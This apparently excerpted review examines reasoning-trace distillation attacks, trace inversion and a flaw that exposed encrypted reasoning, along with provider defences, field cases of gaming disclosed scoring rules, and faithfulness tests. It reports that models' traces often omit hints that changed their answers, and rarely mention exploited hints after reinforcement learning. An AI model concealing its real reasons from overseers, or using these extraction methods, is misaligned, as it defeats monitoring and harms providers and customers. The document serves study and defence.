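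| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Traces rebuilt from those answers and summaries | 77.6% | 42.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's own traces, which are public | 79.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |

Most of the 20.8-point difference on MATH500 arises because training on answers and summaries made the student worse. The rebuilt traces improved on the untouched student by 6.4 points, slightly less than R1's traces, which anyone can use without querying GPT-5 mini. R1 is about as good as GPT-5 mini on these problems, so an attacker who already had R1 gained nothing more from the closed model.

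Inversion did help an attacker with a weaker open model. Zhang and colleagues replaced R1 with a small model called R1-Distill and repeated the test. They trained an inversion model on R1-Distill's traces and applied it to GPT-5 mini's outputs. The student scored 73.2% on MATH500 and 31.6% on JEEBench when trained on the resulting traces, compared with 63.2% and 19.7% when trained on R1-Distill's own. A developer trying to copy the best closed model is in a similar position, because no open model is as good. Zhang and colleagues expect the advantage to grow as the gap between the closed and open models widens, though they didn't test this.

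They also measured how much the summaries themselves help an attacker. This time the target was R1, so they could compare three students: one trained on traces rebuilt from answers alone, one on traces rebuilt from answers and summaries, and one on the real traces. The students scored 66.4%, 71.8% and 79.8% on MATH500, and 29.7%, 36.3% and 44.8% on JEEBench. On both tests, adding summaries produced about two fifths of the improvement over answers alone that the real traces did. The attacker's open model was again R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1, so the inversion model may already have been able to imitate R1's style. Summaries might help more or less against an unrelated model.

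Rebuilt traces worked less well for programming. Zhang and colleagues suspect the traces were too long-winded and too much like mathematics to help a student model write code. *TraceForge* (2026) tries to fix this by training its generator on traces from the student's model family.

### Recovering the hidden traces themselves

Panfilov and colleagues obtained the real reasoning traces, or something very close to them, from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The three providers send the reasoning to the customer as a block of encrypted text instead of keeping it on their own servers between requests. The customer's software returns the block with the next request. A flaw in how the providers handled these blocks let outsiders read them. The researchers told the providers about the flaw before publishing.

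The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they checked its length. On 120 programming problems, the text had close to the number of reasoning tokens that the provider had reported for billing, and it was more detailed than the official summaries. This is good evidence that they recovered most of each trace, though it can't show that every word is right.

The privacy findings are more troubling. Software developers often post logs of their sessions with AI agents online, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 of these blocks from public repositories and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials in them, or roughly one item for every 570 blocks. That rate is low, but a single working password can be enough to do serious damage. At least 62 access keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses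 came from genuine user sessions.

Some of the developers had tried to remove sensitive details before posting, but they couldn't remove those inside the encrypted traces, which they couldn't read. In some cases the personal data had never appeared in anything the user typed, because the model had added it from its stored memory of earlier sessions. While the encryption held, it protected the provider's reasoning but made the customer's own data harder to protect. An organisation that keeps encrypted traces in its explanation records also can't tell whose data they contain, so it has to guard or delete each encrypted block as a whole.

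### Rewriting and marking traces

Some researchers have looked for ways to show people a model's reasoning while making it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) alters the teacher's choice of words so that its answers remain mostly correct but a student trained on the text does badly. A talk on the paper reported that, in one setting, student accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% while the teacher stayed at 80%. The reasoning looked mostly normal, with oddities such as computer codes in a word problem about schoolchildren's money, which the speaker expected an attacker could filter out.

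Javaheri and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to overcome some poisoning of reasoning traces with reinforcement learning. They distilled a very small student from traces with three levels of poisoning, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three levels hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder levels had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and did better than a student that had skipped distillation. Only the heaviest poisoning had a lasting effect, but it made the teacher too bad to sell. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

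PART, a defence from 2025, rewrites each reasoning trace to remove self-talk and reorder the intermediate conclusions. This is meant to keep the trace readable for people while making it less useful for training another model. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam after training on rewritten traces, compared with 54.17 percent after training on the originals. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems, which is a small obstacle for a competitor. PART does still give readers much more of the reasoning than a summary would. Javaheri and colleagues argue that an attacker can rebuild useful traces from any text that keeps the content of the reasoning. They didn't test PART, but it keeps nearly all of that content.

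Providers can also watermark the text to try to recognise a student model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether the watermark would survive if an attacker rebuilt the traces and trained on them. Javaheri and colleagues are more pessimistic, because rephrasing a text often destroys its watermark.

### Blocking extraction

The large providers have concentrated on hiding the raw trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes several protections. The company trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Separate classifiers check inputs and outputs, including anything the model sends to an outside tool. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also ties each trace to the conversation that produced it.

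OpenAI tested these defences with six attacking models that adapted to the replies they received and had only the information available to an outside customer. *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (webindia123, 2026) reports that attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning behind the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model and its safeguards changed together, so the figures don't show which change reduced the success rates. Even at these lower rates, anyone who can try thousands of times will still obtain some traces. OpenAI also looks for groups of accounts that act together.

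Anthropic introduced similar defences in October 2026 and reported up to 99% less suspected extraction (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*). But later that month, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another flaw that had exposed raw traces.

However, a provider that prevented all extraction would still be open to the method of Zhang and colleagues, which rebuilds traces from summaries. How much these defences help therefore depends on how much more useful an exact trace is to an attacker than an approximate one.

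### Are exact traces worth more than approximate ones?

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes in detail an experiment OpenAI ran on this question. A model of the Astra class carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers see and the other on the exact reasoning traces, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. It tested them on two security benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, the latter of which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws. The budget is the amount of text, in weighted tokens, that the student could produce while working on a task.

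| Test | Stage and budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after, about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | after, about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before, about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after, about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

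With the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces scored higher than the one trained on summaries on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concludes that protecting exact traces limits how much capability a copier can take. But on SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries had about a ninth of the other's score before reinforcement learning and four fifths of it afterward. With the small budget, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench.

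Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that students trained on approximate traces and students trained on real ones had similar scores on hard mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. The student was an open Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini Flash 3.6. A weak, unmodified model produced the approximate traces by expanding each teacher's summary and answer. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, the researchers also had real traces, recovered with a variant of the attack by Panfilov and colleagues. In an earlier trial with an open teacher, the student trained on approximate traces was behind after distillation but had caught up by the end of reinforcement learning.

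The experiments differ most in how they used summaries. OpenAI trained its student on the summaries themselves, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded theirs first. Expansion can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues' student scored 11.7% on JEEBench when trained on GPT-5 mini's answers and raw summaries, and 42.3% when trained on traces rebuilt from them. OpenAI's experiment therefore probably overstates the advantage of having exact traces, because it compared them with raw summaries, which a competent attacker would expand before training.

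The tasks also differ. In mathematics, the visible answer often includes most of the derivation, as it does in the vector problem, so an expander has little to fill in. An agent that spends hours looking for a flaw in a program may try dozens of approaches and report only the last. A short summary can't include them all, so an expander would have to invent the rest. OpenAI's exact traces were most useful when the student had room for long work, which fits this explanation. Javaheri and colleagues believe their attack would also work on agents, because agents show many intermediate outputs, but they tested only mathematics.

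OpenAI says it did only light further training with reinforcement learning, which a serious competitor would treat as a main stage. More reinforcement learning might have closed the gap, or the student trained on exact traces might have kept its lead. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to apply reinforcement learning to students larger than 3 billion parameters, and a small student may be unable to use any extra detail in an exact trace. They also based their main comparison on the harder problems. On easy ones, training on expanded summaries sometimes made the student lose more of what it had already learned.

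The two results are therefore compatible. Hiding exact traces seems to do little to stop a competitor from copying mathematical reasoning, but it may well slow the copying of skills needed for long tasks. Training a third student in OpenAI's experiment on expanded summaries of the same security work would do much to settle whether it does.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to single replies can do much more, except where a provider refuses to discuss a whole subject, as Anthropic does with some cybersecurity questions. Leaving steps out of a proof would hinder a researcher who needed it as much as it would hinder an attacker. They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many related requests instead, which is difficult because attackers spread their requests over many accounts.

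### What customers lose

The same measures keep the trace from the organisation that uses the model. In the loan example, a bank that ran its own open model could store the whole trace and later see that the model's reasoning included the applicant's remark about a new job. A bank that rents a closed model gets a summary, which might leave the remark out, and cannot check it against the trace. If the applicant complains, the bank has to answer for the decision, but only the provider can read the fullest account of how the model reached it.

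The loss is more immediate when a model acts as an agent, for example by editing files or sending payments. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what a complex automated process has done. The trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and seeing it in time may allow someone to stop a destructive action. O’Shei accepts that traces are not completely reliable, since they don't always show what produced the result. But according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI itself describes reasoning as potentially a richer signal for monitoring than actions and outputs alone. OpenAI can use this signal, but its customers don't get most of it.

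The new protections also have practical drawbacks. Many developers shorten or edit earlier parts of long conversations to save money. With GPT-6.2 Astra, this discards the reasoning that came after the edited point. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and can lead to worse answers, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic has acknowledged similar drawbacks, including that it charges for requests its filters block.

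OpenAI replies that the danger comes from the exact traces, even when the work they record is harmless. In its experiment, the teacher did authorised programming and defensive security tasks, and the student still became better at exploiting software. OpenAI says that summaries remain available and recommends that developers add to a conversation without rewriting it, or shorten it with OpenAI's own tool, which preserves the later reasoning. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests. Summaries can also protect customers because, as Javaheri and colleagues note, they tend to leave out passwords and other secrets that appear in raw traces.

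This is a reasonable case against giving every customer every trace, but a much weaker one against giving one customer the trace of one disputed decision, because copying a model requires many outputs. After training on 5,000 outputs from GPT-5 mini, Zhang and colleagues' student model scored 67.0% on MATH500, below the 71.2% it had scored before any training. It exceeded its original score only when trained on more outputs. An investigator may need only one trace, which a provider could release in confidence after removing any of its own safety instructions that an attacker could use. This would reveal almost nothing that would help a competitor.

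## Field evidence: what happened after disclosure

Colombia used a poverty score for several years before local officials learned how it worked, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare what happened before and after.

### A poverty score in Colombia

In the early 1990s, Colombia began using a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to direct welfare spending. Municipal workers interviewed families at home, and the central government's computer program calculated each family's score from the answers to about 24 questions on subjects such as schooling, income and housing. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records that 785 of the country's 1,120 municipalities collected on about 18 million urban residents between 1994 and 2003.

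Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, any jump in the number of people at the cut-off score of 47 was too small and erratic to distinguish from zero. From 1998, the number dropped sharply just above the cut-off, and the drop grew in the following years. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people, in a country of about 40 million, had their scores lowered over the whole period. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

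Families could have lied to the interviewer, interviewers could have helped them, or officials could have changed the file afterwards. To find out which, Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the stored answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so the cheats had generally altered the answers rather than the score itself. The researchers then looked for batches of families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and found about 415,000 people in them. Of these people, 91% were interviewed after 1997 and 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

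One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions. Their records also listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. This suggests that someone in the local administration was responsible, since neighbours copying one another's answers is unlikely to have produced such a pattern. The researchers could trace it that far only because the database kept the answers and the names of the staff along with each score.

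Mayors had a motive, since people who gained health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. In the six months before an election, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer. When competitiveness was one standard deviation higher, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no such link in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier.

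Politicians had also used the system before they knew the formula. At first, many people believed an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around the 1994 and 1997 elections. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the first practice strategic and the later one corrupt. Disclosure thus seems to have changed politicians' methods more than their motives, though the new method did much more damage to the score.

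The study has no comparison group, because no municipalities were kept from learning the formula. In the same years, families were also gradually realising that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which would have increased the pressure on officials. But Camacho and Conover ruled out several other explanations. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show no jump at 47. The formula doesn't produce one either when applied to every possible combination of answers. A recession in 1999 could have lowered scores generally, but it wouldn't have caused a jump at exactly 47.

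For a lender or welfare office, the case is mainly a warning about insiders. The government gave the formula to officials who could edit the data, not to the families it scored, and an official could alter thousands of files at once. When the government introduced a new score in 2003, it kept the formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover welcome these changes but also cite Bottia and colleagues, who documented manipulation by individuals under the new system. Secrecy may have stopped officials from targeting the cut-off so precisely, but families could still guess that looking poor would help them qualify.

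### A randomised test in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) had the comparison group that the Colombian study lacked. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how people used their phones, including calls, texts and battery level, but not the content of messages. Many Kenyan lenders calculate credit scores from such data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them.

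A typical weekly offer was up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Participants were randomly assigned to see either this offer alone or the offer and the rule. Those who saw the rule got the formula in plain words, with rounded numbers, and sliders for trying out different behaviour. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an example formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so any response to such a rule was gaming.

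Chance also decided whether the app used an ordinary rule or one built to resist gaming. To build the second kind, the researchers first had to learn how hard each behaviour was to change. They paid participants for single actions, such as sending more texts, and measured the response. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd² in effort and money. The person gains βd − ½cd², which is largest when

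d = β/c.

The ordinary income rule took off 0.395 shillings for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer. The estimated c for texts was only 0.035, so the model predicts that a typical participant who knows the rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week. A resistant rule allows for this in advance. With a single behaviour, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

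where x is what the person would do without any incentive and y is the payment they ought to get. An ordinary rule leaves out β/c. For income, the resistant rule cut the deduction per text to 0.107, which would lead the same participant to send only about 3 fewer. It hardly changed the reward for making calls, which are harder to fake.

People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, so a disclosed rule partly rewards skill at gaming. If everyone shifted by the same amount, adjusting the constant α could correct for the change, and gaming would not reduce accuracy.

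The table shows the typical error, which is the root-mean-square difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all characteristics | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Resistant, all characteristics | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Ordinary, income only | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Resistant, income only | $3.53 | $3.48 |

Disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rules by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. A disclosed resistant rule had an error only 9.3% higher than a secret ordinary one, with a standard error of 4.2 points. This is the increase an organisation would face if it switched to a resistant rule when it disclosed. The disclosed resistant rule's error was about 11% higher than that of a resistant rule kept secret.

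People still tried to game the rules when they were secret. Across all the rules, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the estimates for participants who knew only the prize, and in 75.4% for those who had seen the rule. Many in the first group apparently guessed wrong. For example, people told to act like a high earner tended to send more texts, although that result could be due to chance. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, such wrong guesses seriously harmed a decider that had prepared for gaming. In Nairobi they did little harm, and the resistant rules worked about as well as the ordinary ones when both were secret.

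These percentages may not carry over to a bank. The rules used at most three behaviours, and phone data predicted income and intelligence poorly even before anyone gamed them, so the errors were large from the start. Each offer lasted only a week, which left little time to learn, but the researchers wanted participants to act like people who had already had time to find the tricks. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, they held focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant at the start. That version estimated the cost of transparency at about 8%, using far fewer weeks of data.

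### Disclosure without measurable gaming

The income rule on its own comes closest in these studies to a case where disclosure did no harm. Its error rose by 13 cents when the researchers disclosed the ordinary version and fell by 4 cents when they disclosed the resistant one. Both changes could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors of the four figures range from 18 to 25 cents. But each figure rests on no more than 90 weekly observations, so the researchers could have missed moderate harm.

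An experiment by Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia produced a more mixed result. The government there also uses a household census to decide who is poor enough for aid, and adding a question about flat-screen televisions hinted to families that owning one might count against them. Björkegren and colleagues report that people then under-reported their televisions by 16% in a follow-up survey. Yet the title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper refers to the "(lack of) Distortionary Effects" of such tests. Both can be true if families changed what they told the interviewer but not what they bought. An organisation that can check an input against another source, such as sales records or a bank statement, would then risk less by disclosing it than one that relies on people's own answers.

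### A secret credit score

The credit-scoring case that Björkegren and colleagues cite involved no disclosure. According to a 2015 Bloomberg report, a fraudster spent several months studying which applications an African phone lender approved. The fraudster used 30 SIM cards to generate different patterns of phone use, worked out the lender's rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

In this case, someone extracted the model from approvals and refusals alone, intending to use the result. An explanation with each refusal would presumably have shortened the months this took. But secrecy had also left the lender unprepared, because it evidently treated the patterns as hard to fake. A single press report can't show how common such frauds are, and undetected ones would never reach a newspaper.

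Ordinary customers also respond to what they believe about credit scores. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in a mobile-money account. This is hard to call gaming, since someone who saves more may well be a safer borrower. The survey doesn't show whether the money stayed in the account after the loan came through.

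### Campaigns against language models

The field evidence on language models comes almost entirely from the companies that say others copied them. The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude so they could train their own models on the replies.

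| Accused company | Exchanges | Share | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and, later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | coding by agents, tool use |

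The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces an approximate trace much like those Zhang and colleagues rebuilt from summaries. DeepSeek also used some of its 150,000 exchanges to ask Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which helps with reinforcement learning, and others to ask for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase, but Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges that took. If every exchange from both companies had been aimed at reasoning, the share would be only about 21%, and the true figure is probably much lower.

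Most of the traffic was therefore aimed at ordinary output, such as working code and well-chosen tool calls, which any paying customer receives. Hiding the reasoning would have done little to stop it. But even a small share of traffic aimed at reasoning can matter. The student model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment improved after training on traces rebuilt from 10,000 outputs, a fifteenth of DeepSeek's total, although a large commercial model would presumably need more.

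The counts are uncertain. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the accused companies reached it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the companies' traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Exchanges also vary in size, from a single line to a long program. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from evidence that it describes but doesn't publish, including internet addresses, shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some of this evidence would be hard to explain away if accurate, such as Anthropic's report that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

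Other accusations followed the same pattern. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google made a similar complaint that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The same article says that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, and more in total than the three earlier campaigns combined.

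### A campaign aimed at reasoning

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September is different because its whole purpose was to obtain hidden reasoning. OpenAI first saw the activity in the first week of July. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating exchanges with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with" unauthorised distillation, which stops short of saying that somebody trained a model on the results.

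CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked individuals associated with Moonshot to parts of the campaign, without offering hard evidence. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model that July, and critics immediately accused it of having distilled Western models, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Traces taken that month could hardly have contributed much to the model, so the campaign does little to support the accusation, though earlier copying might.

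The campaign gives some indication of what exact traces are worth. The operators could have bought summaries and expanded them, as Javaheri and colleagues did with good results in mathematics, but they got around the protections instead. They evidently thought the exact text was worth the effort, though they may not have known how well expanding summaries works.

The companies have since blocked many accounts. OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, often closing a whole network at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November announcement. The rate rose noticeably in the summer, which could reflect more copying, better detection or both. A ban count also can't show how many of the closed accounts belonged to one operator who then opened new ones.

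### What the copiers gained

None of these reports measures how much the copied material improved the accused companies' models. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out and could follow it from data collection to launch, but it published no estimate of the benefit. An estimate would require training the same model with and without the copied material, which only the accused companies could do.

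In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers of distillation: the four that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, adds that they accused DeepSeek of using distilled data to train R1 and of falsely claiming to have needed very little computing power. If the agencies are right, the companies gained a lot from distillation, but the agencies were judging how the models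 were developed and did not measure the gains.

The accusers also want governments to act. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin that American companies prefer lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The specialist's comment doesn't dispute the accusations, but the choice to lobby rather than sue affects the evidence, because in a lawsuit Anthropic or OpenAI would have to produce its account records, and DeepSeek or Moonshot could challenge them.

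## Tests of whether explanations give the real reason

An explanation record helps a court or regulator only if it shows why the system decided as it did. Tests have found that an attribution for a scoring model can be accurate in every figure and still support more than one reason for the decision, and that a language model's reasoning trace often omits something that changed the answer.

### Two correct reasons for one refusal

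Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's score as 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €10,000 scores 3, so the lender refuses. To explain the refusal, the lender divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the inputs, as in the card example.

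| Reference profile | Reference's score | Income's share | Debt's share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income 5, debt 1.2 | 6.4 | 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 | −3 × (1 − 1.2) = +0.6 | income |
| income 3.2, debt 0.5 | 4.9 | 2 × (3 − 3.2) = −0.4 | −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5 | debt |

Both calculations are right, but they use different reference profiles. The first compares the applicant with a much richer customer who owes slightly more, so the letter would give low income as the reason. The second compares the applicant with someone on a similar income who owes half as much, so the letter would give high debt as the reason. Unless the letter also includes the reference profile, the applicant can't tell that the lender could have named a different reason.

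The lender can remove an input from the explanation by choosing a reference customer with the same value for it. Income is the only reason if the applicant is compared with an approved customer who has an income of 4 and the same debt of 1, but debt is the only reason if the approved customer has the same income of 3 and a debt of 0.5. The lender can also choose which input to name in a counterfactual explanation, since this applicant could reach the cut-off with either €5,000 more income or about €3,300 less debt.

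### How much the explainer can choose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the freedom to choose among defensible explanations matters most when the two sides have opposed interests. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation and can try several methods. A refused applicant may want grounds to contest the decision, whereas the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. The bank can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it without lying.

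The explanation of a decision can depend on which attribution method and reference data the explainer chooses. One experiment applied four attribution methods to the same person and model, trained on the Adult census data with 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to the first input, while a counterfactual-based method put the most weight on the ninth. Another experiment used an artificial example with two population groups. It kept the method and model fixed and changed only the reference data, from the person's own group to the whole population. This moved almost the entire attribution from one input to the other.

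Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest matched on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. On German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 possible counterfactuals under an ordinary black-box model. For a typical applicant, Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

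Researchers trained two versions of a breast-cancer classifier, one on the correct diagnoses and one on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second had no real pattern to learn, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A plausible attribution is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a real pattern.

Most of these are examples chosen to show what can happen, so they don't establish how often methods disagree about real loan decisions. In another of the paper's examples, LIME and SHAP gave partly similar results. The methods also measure different things, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. Bordt and colleagues accept this but argue that it is the problem, because it leaves an outsider with no principled ground for rejecting the bank's choice. They conclude that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision.

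The two-input example supports a milder conclusion, that the ambiguity appears when the lender reduces its decision to one main reason. Anyone who has the formula, the cut-off and the applicant's figures knows exactly how the lender reached that refusal. The ambiguity would shrink if the lender stated its reference point or gave both reasons.

Organisations can also falsify explanations deliberately, as Bordt and colleagues note.

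### What one applicant can check

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an automated system that gives false reasons for its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. Someone he refuses can check that they are wearing white shoes and that they didn't get in, but not whether he refuses everyone in white shoes.

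To explain decision b by reason a is to claim that a always leads to b, but the person who receives the explanation sees only one case in which both are true. A dishonest provider can therefore decide with a rule that uses a forbidden input, then present a different rule that ignores this input and gives the same result for this person. Such a rule always exists, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules on the permitted inputs give any particular person the decision they received. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that nobody can detect the substitution from a single answer.

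The proof assumes that the user sees only the service's replies and that nothing ties the provider to one model. But it also requires the provider to always give an explanation that fits both the user's data and the decision. Allowing vaguer explanations, such as a short list of main reasons, would make deception easier.

The result no longer holds once people can compare cases. If one person is turned away for wearing white shoes but another in white shoes gets in, the shoes weren't the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted inputs but different decisions. Every rule that depends on a forbidden input produces at least one such pair, so a tester who checks enough cases will eventually find one.

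To see how long finding an incoherent pair might take, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then swapped these inputs between real applicants. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of tests, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They say that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. The earlier formula for repeated attempts (pass@k) gives lower figures, about 110 and 1,700, but even these are far more than one applicant could submit. Finding no incoherent pair wouldn't prove that the lender was honest unless the tester had tried every possible case.

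These tests resemble model extraction, so a service that lets the public send hundreds of test cases is also easy to copy. Query limits slow copying, but they also stop outsiders from checking the explanations. A regulator or auditor with private access could run the tests without exposing the model to everyone.

Bordt and colleagues go further and say that an examiner who can query a model should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. Such tests are a good way to find out whether a lender treats women or foreigners differently, but they are less useful to an applicant disputing a single refusal. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out that evidence about a system's overall performance can't establish blame or innocence for a particular decision.

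### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace may omit the real reason for an answer, even though it comes before the answer and might therefore seem more trustworthy than an attribution computed afterwards. Researchers usually test a trace's faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, they check whether the trace mentions the professor's opinion as a reason.

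In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete. After a model learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

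Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which traces mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Traces were least likely to mention the hint when it was the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%).

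Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A bank that saved only the model's answer would lose most of the evidence that something had influenced it.

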